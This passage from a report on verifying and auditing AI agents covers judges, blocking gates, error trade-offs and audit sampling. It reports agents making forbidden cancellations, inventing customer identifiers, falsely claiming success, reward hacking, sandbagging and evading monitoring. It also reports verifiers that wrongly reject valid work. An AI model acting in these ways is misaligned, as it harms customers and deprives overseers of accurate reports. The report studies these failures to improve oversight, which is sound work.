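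Five model judges then tried to tell these false successes from genuine ones in a sample of about 300 runs. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The best result came from hiding the agent's closing message, which suggests that confident wording misleads the judges.

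The comparison left out runs in which the agent admitted failure, and the judges gave those runs much higher failure scores than they gave false successes. Im therefore goes too far in reading the result as evidence that judges are poor at identifying failed runs in general. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, and Sol's results suggest that newer ones may do better.

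A simple classifier that learned from word patterns in labelled runs did far better than the judges. If reviewers read only the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking. However, half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A company would need some labelled runs of its own before relying on such a classifier.

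The table shows how the verifiers would treat four kinds of failure. The first row is the observed cancellation, and the other rows give the verdicts expected from these results.

| What the agent does | Final-state scoring | Write rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a forbidden cancellation | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Claims a refund but makes no write | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
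| Moves the customer to the wrong flight | Rejects | Accepts | Often accepts |
| Makes an allowed cancellation without checking the booking date | Accepts | Accepts | Probably accepts |

All three probably accept the run in the last row, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Catching the problem requires a verifier that checks the trace for the missing look-up. This matters for current agents too. Both agents in Im's study date from April 2025, but *Soteria* recorded 29 violations of its formal rules over 50 airline tasks with the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

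Human ratings also depend on what the raters are asked. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel rated its satisfaction with agents on a scale from 1 to 7. One agent completed no tasks because its runs stopped after a limited number of steps, yet its average rating was 4.64. The standard agent, which completed 67% of its tasks, averaged 4.15. The interrupted conversations seemed helpful turn by turn. Even a judge that matched these satisfaction ratings perfectly would be a very poor measure of task completion.

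### Why the gates made little difference

The same runs also tested whether a gate could prevent forbidden writes. GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy in its prompt, checked each proposed write. There were four settings:

1. No gate.
2. The gate records its objection, and the write goes ahead.
3. The gate sends its objection to the agent, which may revise the write up to twice. The last version goes ahead even if the gate still objects.
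4. As in the third setting, but if the gate still objects after the revisions, it blocks the write and ends the run.

Without gates, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%). Nearly all were in airline cases, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in retail. Many airline cases are designed to tempt the agent into breaking a rule, and few retail cases require a refusal.

Im compared the first and last settings on the same cases and found no statistically significant effect. The most encouraging result was for GPT-4.1-mini on airline cases, where the forbidden write occurred only without the gate in 11 pairs of runs and only with it in 4. For GPT-4.1 on retail cases, the gate seemed to do harm. By the write rule, 17 runs that were right without the gate were wrong with it, and only 4 changed the other way. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time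 in a single test, but it was not significant after correction for the eight tests. With so few changed runs, a moderate benefit or a moderate harm is still possible.

The traces suggest that the retail gate made mistakes because it received a digest of the conversation instead of the whole record. The digest contained the first 800 characters of each of the latest 20 messages, or of only the latest 8 if it would otherwise exceed 6,000 characters. In one run, a customer wanted to modify an order, which the policy allows while the order is pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the digest omitted it. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing in the conversation confirmed the status, and then ended the run. In another run, the customer had proved their identity early on, but the digest had dropped those messages. The gate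 kept objecting that the customer was unidentified, and the agent eventually gave up. Final-state scoring rejected both runs, and the judge accepted both.

About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline results, which fits the pattern of harm in retail. But Im confirmed the fault in only these two runs and did not repeat the experiment with a fixed digest, so nobody knows how much of the difference the fault caused.

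The gate may have let so many forbidden airline writes through because it used the same model as the judge, and that model had accepted every confirmed forbidden write even when given the policy. Missing evidence doesn't explain this result either. The gate also blocked very little, ending only 15 runs.

A gate with better evidence and more useful feedback may do better. *PolicyGuard* uses the dialogue to check whether the agent has met the conditions for a write, and reports any missing condition to the agent. On τ²-bench, it reduced the share of writes made without a required look-up for every agent tested, by a factor of 8.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Im measured a different outcome, since a write without a look-up may still be allowed, but the reduction suggests that Im's disappointing result is due more to the particular gate tested than to gates in general.

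## What blocking prevents and what it costs

A gate that blocked every write would have prevented all the forbidden writes in Im's study, but it would also have failed every customer who was entitled to a change. Its false acceptance rate would be zero and its false rejection rate 100%, so a low false acceptance rate alone does not make a verifier good. Most real verifiers fall between this gate and one that accepts everything, and developers can usually make them stricter or more lenient.

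### Moving the threshold

Suppose a judge scores each output from 0 to 100, and a gate lets through everything at or above a threshold. The table gives hypothetical results for the stronger agent from the opening example, with 600 correct outputs and 400 wrong ones. A threshold of 70 produces the same error rates as before.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Wrong outputs let through | Correct outputs lost |
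|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accepts everything) | 100% | 0% | 400 | 0 |
| 50 | 30% | 3% | 120 | 18 |
| 70 | 10% | 10% | 40 | 60 |
| 90 | 1% | 45% | 4 | 270 |
| Above 100 (blocks everything) | 0% | 100% | 0 | 600 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 stops 80 more wrong outputs and loses 42 more correct ones. Raising it from 70 to 90 stops only 36 more wrong outputs and loses another 210 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong output does about six times as much harm as losing a correct one. For the weaker agent, which gets 100 of 1,000 outputs right, raising the threshold from 70 to 90 stops 81 wrong outputs and loses 35 correct ones. A strict threshold therefore loses fewer correct outputs for each wrong one it stops when most outputs are wrong.

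Changing a verifier's threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, whereas a better verifier can lower both. The same trade-off can occur in judges that give no score. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* tested the effect of giving its judge, Gandalf, written guidance on banking conventions. With the guidance, Gandalf marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It caught more of the unmet criteria, but more of its rejections were wrong, and its overall score did not measurably change.

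### Similar scores, opposite errors

The same paper compares several verifiers on 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks. People judged 236 of the criteria unmet and 160 met. The overall score is F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria that a verifier rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. All three verifiers in the table used Gemini 3 Flash, and the counts are averages over three passes. The last row shows the score a program would get by rejecting every criterion.

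| Verifier | F1 | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.955 | 15 (6%) | 6 (4%) |
| Archipelago | 0.842 | 6 (3%) | 80 (50%) |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.827 | 49 (21%) | 30 (19%) |
| Reject everything | 0.747 | 0 (0%) | 160 (100%) |

Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge have similar F1 scores, but as gates they would behave very differently. Archipelago would let through almost no bad work and block half of the good work. Its input is text extracted from the changed files, which may not show whether the agent sent a message or booked an appointment. This fits the earlier pattern of careful judges rejecting good runs when they lack evidence. Rejecting everything gives a surprisingly high F1 of 0.747, the same score Agent-as-a-Judge got with GPT-5.4-Mini.

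Changing the model behind a verifier can also change the balance between wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections. On 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted about 115 and wrongly rejected 111. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it wrongly accepted about 22 and wrongly rejected 266. The F1 scores (0.864 and 0.849) differed by less than the margin of error, so a team that tracked only F1 could switch models without noticing that wrongful rejections had more than doubled.

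### When no verdict arrives

The verifiers in *TeamBench* erred mostly by accepting bad work. In each team, a planner read the requirements, an executor did the work, and a verifier approved or rejected it. The verifier could read the requirements and the executor's test logs but could not run tests. *TeamBench* tried every assignment of three models to the three roles, which gave each model 675 runs as verifier. A program then tested the finished work.

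| Verifier | Runs without a verdict | Failing work accepted | Valid work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 122 (18%) | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 344 (51%) | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 476 (71%) | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| All | 942 (47%) | 384 of 778 (49%) | 20 of 305 (7%) |

Gemini 3 Flash was worse than the other two on both kinds of error, so a different threshold can't fully explain the difference. It often repeated, without checking, the executor's claim to have finished. Of the 669 pieces of work that the three verifiers accepted, 57% failed the tests. Faulty tests may account for some of this, but the verifiers still accepted 38.7% of failing work on a subset of tasks that the researchers had audited.

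The missing verdicts matter because a real system has to do something with work that nobody has judged. The paper also gives a lower false acceptance rate of 22.3%, which counts all 942 missing verdicts as rejections of failing work. Some of that work may have been valid, so the next table uses an assumed valid share of 28%, the same as in the runs with a verdict.

| Work without a verdict | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
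|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 49% | 7% |
| Blocked | 26% | 50% |
| Let through | 73% | 4% |

The 28% is probably too high, because many of these runs crashed or ran out of time. Even so, blocking unjudged work makes the verifier look much safer only because it also stops valid work. A report that leaves out the missing verdicts describes neither the policy of blocking unjudged work nor the policy of letting it through.

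It's less clear whether the verifiers helped the teams overall. In a test on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, but every role in that test used Gemini 3 Flash, the least reliable of the three verifiers. On a separate set of 90 tasks, the teams' pass rate was higher with a verifier for 7 of the 13 models tested and lower for 5. With Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier raised the pass rate from 33.3% to 37.8%.

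A wrongful objection can also damage good work, not just delay it. In one Django task, the executor had written a patch that would have improved the team's score. The verifier requested an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke one of the original tests while adding it.

### What happens after a block

Sah and colleagues measured the effect of blocking on agents that serve airline and retail customers. They compared an agent working alone with one that had a planner and a verifier. The verifier checked each proposed action against the policy and sent objections back for revision. They used a script that looked for rule violations to divide the runs into safe successes, unsafe successes and failures. The same model played every role. Each setting had 150 airline runs or 345 retail runs.

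| Model and domain | Safe successes, alone / with verifier | Unsafe successes, alone / with verifier | Failures, alone / with verifier | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% / 0.0% | 22.7% / 23.3% | 77.3% / 76.7% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% / 0.6% | 21.2% / 20.9% | 78.8% / 78.5% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% / 4.7% | 28.0% / 20.7% | 71.3% / 74.7% | 2.2 times |
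| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% / 2.9% | 2.3% / 2.6% | 95.1% / 94.5% | 2.0 times |

The verifier at least doubled the amount of text the models processed and changed the outcomes very little. The exception may be GLM-4-9B on airline cases, where unsafe successes fell by 7 points and safe ones rose from one run to seven. Those numbers are small, so much of the difference could be due to chance. A version of the verifier without the policy did about as well, so the policy text doesn't seem to have helped.

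Most of the unsafe successes involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a retail customer didn't want to give any identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the software accepted this, and the run received full credit.

The paper's most favourable figure is that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in retail. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. The script found invented identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, so at least 625 of the 690 runs with a verifier contained them. If one such action got through in each of those runs, the verifier would have had to block about 10,000 others to reach 94.1%, but the paper's counts imply fewer than 3,000 rejections in the whole study. The figure may cover only the kinds of violation that the verifier recognised, in which case it is a poor measure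 of how many got through.

Some agents completed more tasks when conversations were longer. Working alone, GLM-4-9B had completed 14.7% of airline tasks by turn 10 and 28.7% by turn 30. With the verifier, its rate rose from 14.0% to 25.3% over the same turns. GPT-OSS-20B was faster, and the verifier mostly delayed it. By turn 5 it had completed 16.0% of airline tasks alone and 9.3% with the verifier, but by turn 15 the two rates were almost equal.

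Sah and colleagues don't report unsafe successes by turn, but in a separate experiment they varied the maximum length of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. The success rate rose from 3.2% with a limit of 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, and then stopped rising. Safe successes stayed near zero at every length, so almost all of the additional completed tasks broke a rule. In the main experiment, the same model completed about 21% of retail tasks with the same 15-turn limit. Sah and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, but it seems too large for that, so these results are weak evidence even for the trend.

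They conclude that agents rarely recover from a block, but these agents failed most of the time whether or not the verifier intervened. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 20.9% of the airline runs where something had blocked it at least once, and in 23.3% of all its airline runs with the verifier, so a block made little difference. The recovery rate of nearly zero in retail is based on only three runs with a safety rejection. Across both models and domains, 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither.

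A stronger agent might make better use of an objection. In one airline run, the agent tried to change a booking without first checking the customer's identity, and the verifier stopped it. The agent then asked for the details and completed the task safely. Blocking can also increase the number of completed tasks, because a run with a forbidden change often fails anyway. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that program checks before each action significantly raised success rates. The gates in Im's study, by contrast, did not clearly reduce forbidden writes.

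### Rejections that were wrong

Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures of computer-use agents on five benchmarks and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 of these cases, the agent had completed the task but the benchmark's checker had rejected it. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. The evidence for another five runs was unclear.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures examined | Checker rejected completed work | Broken task |
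|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In a WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the run as a failure. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. A better checker would help only in the first case. The other two need repairs to the task or its environment, and counting them as the agent's failures understates its ability.

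The 15.3% comes from only 150 runs, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 22%. It also depends on who judged the verdicts. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, many of which were disputed, one group of people marked 20.2% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the model judges marked only 7.7% wrong.

The 10.7% is the share of rejections that hit completed work, whereas a false rejection rate is the share of completed work that was rejected. Suppose a checker makes no wrongful acceptances. If it rejects 700 of 1,000 runs, and 10.7% of those rejections are wrong, it has rejected 75 of 375 completed tasks, or 20%. If it rejects only 300 runs, with the same percentage wrong, it has rejected 32 of 732, or 4%. Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit can't show how many tasks were completed in total or how many recorded successes were wrong.

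### Stopping a run early

A verifier can also check a run several times while it is in progress and stop it when failure looks likely. Each check adds a chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded. If that chance were 5% per check, independent of the other checks, ten checks would stop about 40% of such runs.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a way to turn any judge's running score into a stopping rule that limits this risk:

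1. Collect finished runs with the judge's score at each step and a label for the final result.
2. Use some of them to estimate how much more typical a series of scores is of failed runs than of successful ones.
3. For each successful run in the rest, record the highest value this ratio reached at any step.
4. Set a threshold that only the permitted share of successful runs ever exceeded, with a margin for the small sample.
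5. Stop a new run as soon as its ratio passes the threshold.

After step $t$, the ratio is

$$M_t = \frac{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{run fails})}{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{run succeeds})}.$$

Because the threshold comes from the highest value in each whole run, the limit holds however many times the rule checks a run. With the paper's settings, a limit of 10% requires at least 49 successful runs to set the threshold. With fewer, the rule meets the limit only because it never stops anything.

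The guarantee depends on new successful runs resembling the ones used to set the threshold. A new agent, judge or mix of tasks could invalidate it, as it could a correction based on old error rates. The rule also isn't guaranteed to catch any particular share of failing runs. Developers can set the threshold on failing runs instead to limit missed failures, which would probably suit a safety gate better.

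On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the limit was 40%. The rule stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Comparing the judge's raw score with a fixed cutoff stopped 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones, well over the limit. A safe threshold on the raw score, without the ratio, stopped only 36% of failing runs and 12% of successful ones. The ratio therefore separated successful runs from failing ones much better, although few developers would accept losing 31% of their successful runs.

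The savings were modest on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The rule kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping a random 16% of the questions would have kept about 84% of the accuracy with a similar number of tokens. On the dataset where it did best, the rule kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### What to report about a blocking verifier

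Anyone deciding whether to use a blocking verifier needs these figures:

- The false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, with the counts behind them.
- Unsafe acceptances, counted separately from other wrong acceptances.
- Missing verdicts, and whether the system blocks the work or lets it through.
- Safely completed tasks with and without the verifier, on the same cases, and the added cost.

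*TeamBench* covers most of this list but doesn't count unsafe acceptances. Sah and colleagues count unsafe successes and completed tasks, but not how often their verifier blocked actions that the policy allowed. They mention that it sometimes misclassified permitted identity checks as changes to data, so some of its rejections were probably wrong.

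## How to draw an audit sample from recorded runs

Most figures that describe a verifier depend on human labels, and people can label only a small fraction of an agent's runs. Reading only the suspicious runs, such as those that a verifier flagged or on which two verifiers disagreed, is a good way to find bugs, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a verifier is wrong. Such a sample leaves out every run on which the verifiers made the same mistake, and it has a much higher share of difficult runs than the agent's work as a whole.

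### What a hand-picked sample can't estimate

Adeniji and colleagues openly report this problem in their own study. They corrupted some of a calculator's answers and used programs to label how agents reacted. One of the researchers then checked the labels on 90 of 180 traces from a pilot. The reviewer chose which traces to read, partly by following the programs' flags, and could see the automatic labels throughout. For 67 of the 90, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The program that scores final answers agreed with the reviewer every time, but all of these comparisons came from those 67 traces.

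Nobody knows each trace's chance of being chosen, so the results describe only the traces the reviewer read. Choosing difficult traces probably lowered the agreement, and showing the labels probably raised it, but there is no way to tell which effect was larger. Two other people later labeled 40 randomly drawn traces without seeing any labels. On whether the agent had re-checked the calculator, the program matched one annotator on 31 traces (78%) and the other on 27 (68%), compared with 83% in the first review. These samples are small, and the two annotators agreed with each other on only 30 of the 40 traces, so part of the drop may be because the question is hard.

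Reading only rejected work has a similar flaw. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, had models write programs to simulate electricity grids, and accepted a program if its numerical answer matched a reference. They reviewed tasks on which a model had passed this check with both their full method and a simpler one. The programs carried out the requested analysis in 88% of cases with the full method and in 66% with the simpler one. An audit of only rejected programs would have missed the accepted programs that did not carry out the requested analysis.

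### A worked example

Suppose a company has 10,000 recorded runs and two verifiers. It acts on the verdicts of verifier A and uses verifier B as a second opinion. It can afford 400 careful labels, which it might use as follows:

1. List every recorded run and group the runs by their verdicts.
2. Decide how many runs to label in each group.
3. Have a random number generator choose them before anyone reads a trace.
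4. Label every chosen run, and keep a record of how likely each one was to be chosen.

| Group | Runs | Labelled | Found wrong | Runs that each label represents | Estimated wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 7,000 | 200 | 6 | 35 | 210 |
| Only A accepts | 800 | 100 | 45 | 8 | 360 |
| A rejects | 2,200 | 100 | 80 | 22 | 1,760 |

The *inclusion probability* is the known chance that a run enters the audit sample. In the first group it is 200 in 7,000, or 1 in 35. To estimate totals for all the runs, the company weights each label by the inverse of this probability, so each of the six errors in the first group counts as 35.

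By this estimate, about 570 of the 7,800 runs that A accepted were wrong, or 7.3%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 51 out of 300, or 17%, because a third of the labeled runs came from a group that makes up only a tenth of A's acceptances. Reading only the disputed runs would miss the estimated 210 wrong runs that both verifiers accepted.

The variance of the 7.3% follows from a standard formula for grouped samples. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ runs and a share $W_h$ of A's acceptances, and people label $n_h$ of its runs and find a share $p_h$ wrong, the variance is approximately

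$$\sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 10%. The formula relies on an approximation that can fail when a sample contains very few errors. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a method for checking whether models have already seen benchmark questions, therefore reports a second, more conservative interval that holds for any sample size. Adapted to this example, that interval runs from 0% to 16%. It is so wide because it does not account for how rare errors were in the largest group.

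The company also needs the 100 labels from the runs that A rejected to estimate A's false acceptance rate, which is 570 out of 2,330, or about 24% (roughly 18% to 31%). Without those labels, the rate could be anywhere from 21%, if every rejection was right, to 100%, if every rejection was a mistake.

Im's τ²-bench study used weights like these, and so did Adeniji and colleagues when they tested a program that looks for *quiet replacements*, where an agent substitutes the right value for a corrupted one without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Annotators labelled 30 of the 1,020 events the program had flagged and 30 of the 2,148 it hadn't. One annotator found 20 quiet replacements among the flagged events and 10 among the others. With weighting, these labels give an estimate that the program catches 50% of quiet replacements. Without it, the estimate would be two thirds,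 because the calculation would ignore that each label from the second group represents about twice as many events.

### Runs that can't be drawn

A run that isn't on the list from which the sample is drawn has an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for that. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise *reward hacking*, which means satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. It left out traces longer than 32,000 tokens, so its results don't cover the longest runs, which may be the ones where auditors most need help.

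Runs without a verdict should be a separate group in the audit. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often agents reached the right answer without doing the work, which is a form of reward hacking. For a Gemini model, the rate was 25.8% of all 97 tasks assessed, or 36.2% of those with a verdict. If every run without a verdict was also reward hacking, the rate across all tasks would be 54.6%. Labelling a random sample of these runs would narrow the range between 25.8% and 54.6%.

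### Adding a prediction for every run

The company in the example used the verdicts only to sort runs into three groups. It probably knows more about each run, such as its length, the tools the agent used and the judge's score. *Augmented weighting* uses this information to predict a result for every run, then uses the labelled runs to correct the predictions. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if run $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, $m_i$ the predicted chance that it is wrong, and $\varphi_i$ its inclusion probability. $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the run and 0 if they didn't. For $n$ runs, the estimated share of wrong runs is

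$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i-m_i)\right].$$

An unlabelled run contributes only its prediction. A labelled run also contributes the prediction's error, multiplied by the inverse of the inclusion probability.

Suppose the predictions add up to 250 wrong runs for the 7,000 runs that both verifiers accepted, and to 8 for the 200 labelled runs. People found 6 wrong runs among those 200, so the predictions were too high by 2. Each labelled run represents 35 runs, so the corrected estimate is 250 − 2 × 35 = 180. This is lower than the earlier estimate of 210 because the sample happened to have a slightly higher predicted share of wrong runs than the whole group (4.0% compared with 3.6%).

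Bad predictions make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as no run's own label influences its prediction. A common way to ensure this is to split the runs into several parts and predict each part's results from the labels in the others. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, works on the same principle.

Ameur and colleagues used augmented weighting for the random audits in their four-agent simulation. In another simulation, they compared it with a label-free estimate of the success rate, inferred from how often three judges agreed. As the judges' errors became more alike, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With human labels for a random 10% of runs, the average error of augmented weighting stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points, because errors the judges share don't affect the human labels. The simulation treats those labels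 as perfect, which favors the audit somewhat.

### Where labels are most useful

A label tells an auditor most when the result is hard to predict. If 97% of the runs in a group are right, one more label from it will probably reveal little, while in a group with as many right runs as wrong ones each label is a surprise. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when each run's inclusion probability is proportional to

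$$\sqrt{m_i(1-m_i)}.$$

In the example, this means sampling the disputed runs at almost three times the rate of the runs that both verifiers accepted. The table compares four ways to use the 400 labels to estimate the share of all runs that are wrong, which is about 23%.

| Labels from the three groups | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample, verdicts ignored | ±4.1 points |
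| In proportion to group size (280, 32, 88) | ±2.7 points |
| As in the example (200, 100, 100) | ±2.5 points |
| Best division (about 190, 65, 145) | ±2.4 points |

Using the verdicts at all provides most of the improvement, and finding the best division adds very little here. The best division for one question also may not suit another.

Auditors can't know the best way to divide the audit among groups before it starts, but they can label a small random pilot and use it to plan a second wave. This may not be worth the trouble. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, a uniform random audit had a variance 7.7% above the best possible. The two-wave audit's variance was 7.6% above the best possible with 20,000 runs and 1.8% above it with 500,000. The gain would be larger if some groups were much more uncertain than others.

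Every group also needs a minimum inclusion probability. Suppose a pilot labels 50 of the runs that both verifiers accepted. If 3% of that group are wrong, the pilot has about a 22% chance of finding no errors. The rule would then treat the group as error-free and stop sampling it, although it contains 210 wrong runs. A minimum also prevents extreme weights. If every run has at least a 1% chance of selection, no label counts for more than 100 runs.

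### When the audit finds nothing

Unsafe acceptances may be so rare that a random sample contains none. This doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a share $p$ of runs are unsafe, the chance that $n$ independent random runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one for which this chance is 5%, and solving for it gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

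If 60 runs contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. These limits assume the runs are independent. Running each of three cases 20 times also gives 60 runs, but they provide little evidence about any other case.

Serious problems can easily be rare enough for a small random audit to miss them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used model judges to study 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of overstating success, and about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. If 2% of runs have a problem, a random audit of 60 runs has about a 30% chance of including none of them.

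A screening verifier can help by concentrating the unsafe runs in a smaller group. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs are unsafe, and a verifier flags 80% of those along with 5% of the others. People who read all 650 flagged runs will find 160 unsafe ones. Without the verifier, they would have to read thousands of runs to find that many. The remaining uncertainty is about the 9,350 runs that the verifier cleared, which include the other 40 unsafe ones. If people read a random 300 of the cleared runs and find nothing unsafe, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the cleared runs, or about 94, are unsafe.

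### Checking the results before the audit is finished

Labelling is slow, so auditors are tempted to check the interval after each label and stop when it seems decisive. This raises the chance of error above the 5% that an ordinary 95% interval allows for a single check. Each extra check is another opportunity for error, and an auditor is particularly likely to stop when a result is extreme by chance.

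Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each, with a check after every run. Ordinary intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. The approximation behind these intervals is poor when there are few labels, so some of the failures may have come very early.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of labels in advance and calculate the interval once. The alternative is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are valid however often the auditor looks. One way to build it is to imagine, for each possible success rate, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each label that the true rate is different. If the true rate is 70%, the gambler betting against 70% can't expect to make money, and the chance of that gambler ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The interval contains every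 rate whose gambler has not yet reached $20.

In the same simulation, confidence sequences contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of the audits. But at the end they were wider on average than the ordinary intervals, so an auditor who is willing to wait for a fixed number of labels will usually get a more precise answer from an ordinary interval. If an audit covers several agents, each one needs a stricter threshold. With four agents, for example, each gambler would have to reach $80.

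This guarantee is for one unchanging agent on independently drawn tasks. It doesn't cover an agent that the developer updates halfway through, or an auditor who works through a small, fixed archive without drawing the same run twice. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a method called ATLAS for fixed archives. They tested it on 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, where landowners may receive payments based on the diversity of species on their land. It works like this:

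1. Group the records by their label and by features such as the camera they came from, and predict how often an expert would change the labels in each group.
2. Choose a group at random, favoring large groups with uncertain labels but giving every group some chance.
3. Have an expert check one random record from it, and weight the difference between the finding and the prediction by the inverse of the group's chance of selection.
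4. Update the predictions and the confidence sequence, and stop when the interval is narrow enough.

To estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, ATLAS typically needed 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier confidence sequence that drew records uniformly. An ordinary interval from a fixed random sample would have needed 1,481, even if the auditor had known the true variance beforehand. But on two of the other three datasets, the ordinary interval needed fewer checks than ATLAS.

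ATLAS can also give more weight to errors that matter more. If a classifier mistakes cattle for a lion, it adds a rare species to the record and inflates the diversity score, whereas confusing two common species may hardly change the score. In the Kenyan data, the diversity score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones. An audit of agents could similarly count a forbidden payment more heavily than a badly worded reply. But Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on wildlife records, images and text, not on agents' traces. The savings depend on knowing which groups are likely to contain errors, and agents' mistakes may be harder to group than a wildlife classifier's.

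### Using models to screen traces

Some archives are too large for people to search without help. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the evaluator METR (2026) had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the work to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the analysis cost about $400,000 in model use and quotes METR's warning that one reviewing model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

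CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published advice based on its own search for cheating in evaluations. It started by making its model reviewers deliberately overzealous, for example by asking them to flag any internet search, because people can discard a false alarm but will never see a case the model missed. CAISI used several models and examined the traces they disagreed on to find unclear rules. The reviewers became more reliable when they were told whether the agent had succeeded and what the intended solution was. CAISI also required them to give the number of the suspicious message so that a person could check it quickly, and it stored the human labels for later tests. These labels are useful for improving the reviewers, but if they cover only flagged traces, they can't be used to estimate how many cases the reviewers missed.

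Several groups have measured how often models are right when they review agent runs. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported in November 2026 that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, but that reviewers would face three false alarms for every two real catches. The underlying study is the October pilot by Hall and Thompson, in which the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) when the false alarm rate was set at 5% of clean runs.

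The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on how common bad runs are, as does the share of accepted work that is wrong. If about 3% of runs were bad, a reviewer that catches 98% of bad runs and flags 5% of clean ones would raise three false alarms for every two catches. With only 0.1% of runs bad, the same reviewer would raise about 50 false alarms for every catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models aren't good enough when nearly every case must be caught, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. However, false alarms also distort that estimate. In the earlier example, 2% of runs were unsafe, but the verifier flagged 6.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 2% if the auditor knows that the verifier flags 5% of clean runs. If the verifier actually flags 6% of clean runs and the auditor still assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is 3.3%. An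 auditor can therefore use a verifier to measure how common a rare behavior is only if the verifier's false alarm rate on the runs in question is known very precisely.

False alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3% across six models that Quan and colleagues tested on the same task with the same threshold. The four strongest models that they could test on every dataset were also 11 to 16 points less accurate on traces with many steps and tool calls than on other material, and caught a much smaller share of the reward hacking in those traces.

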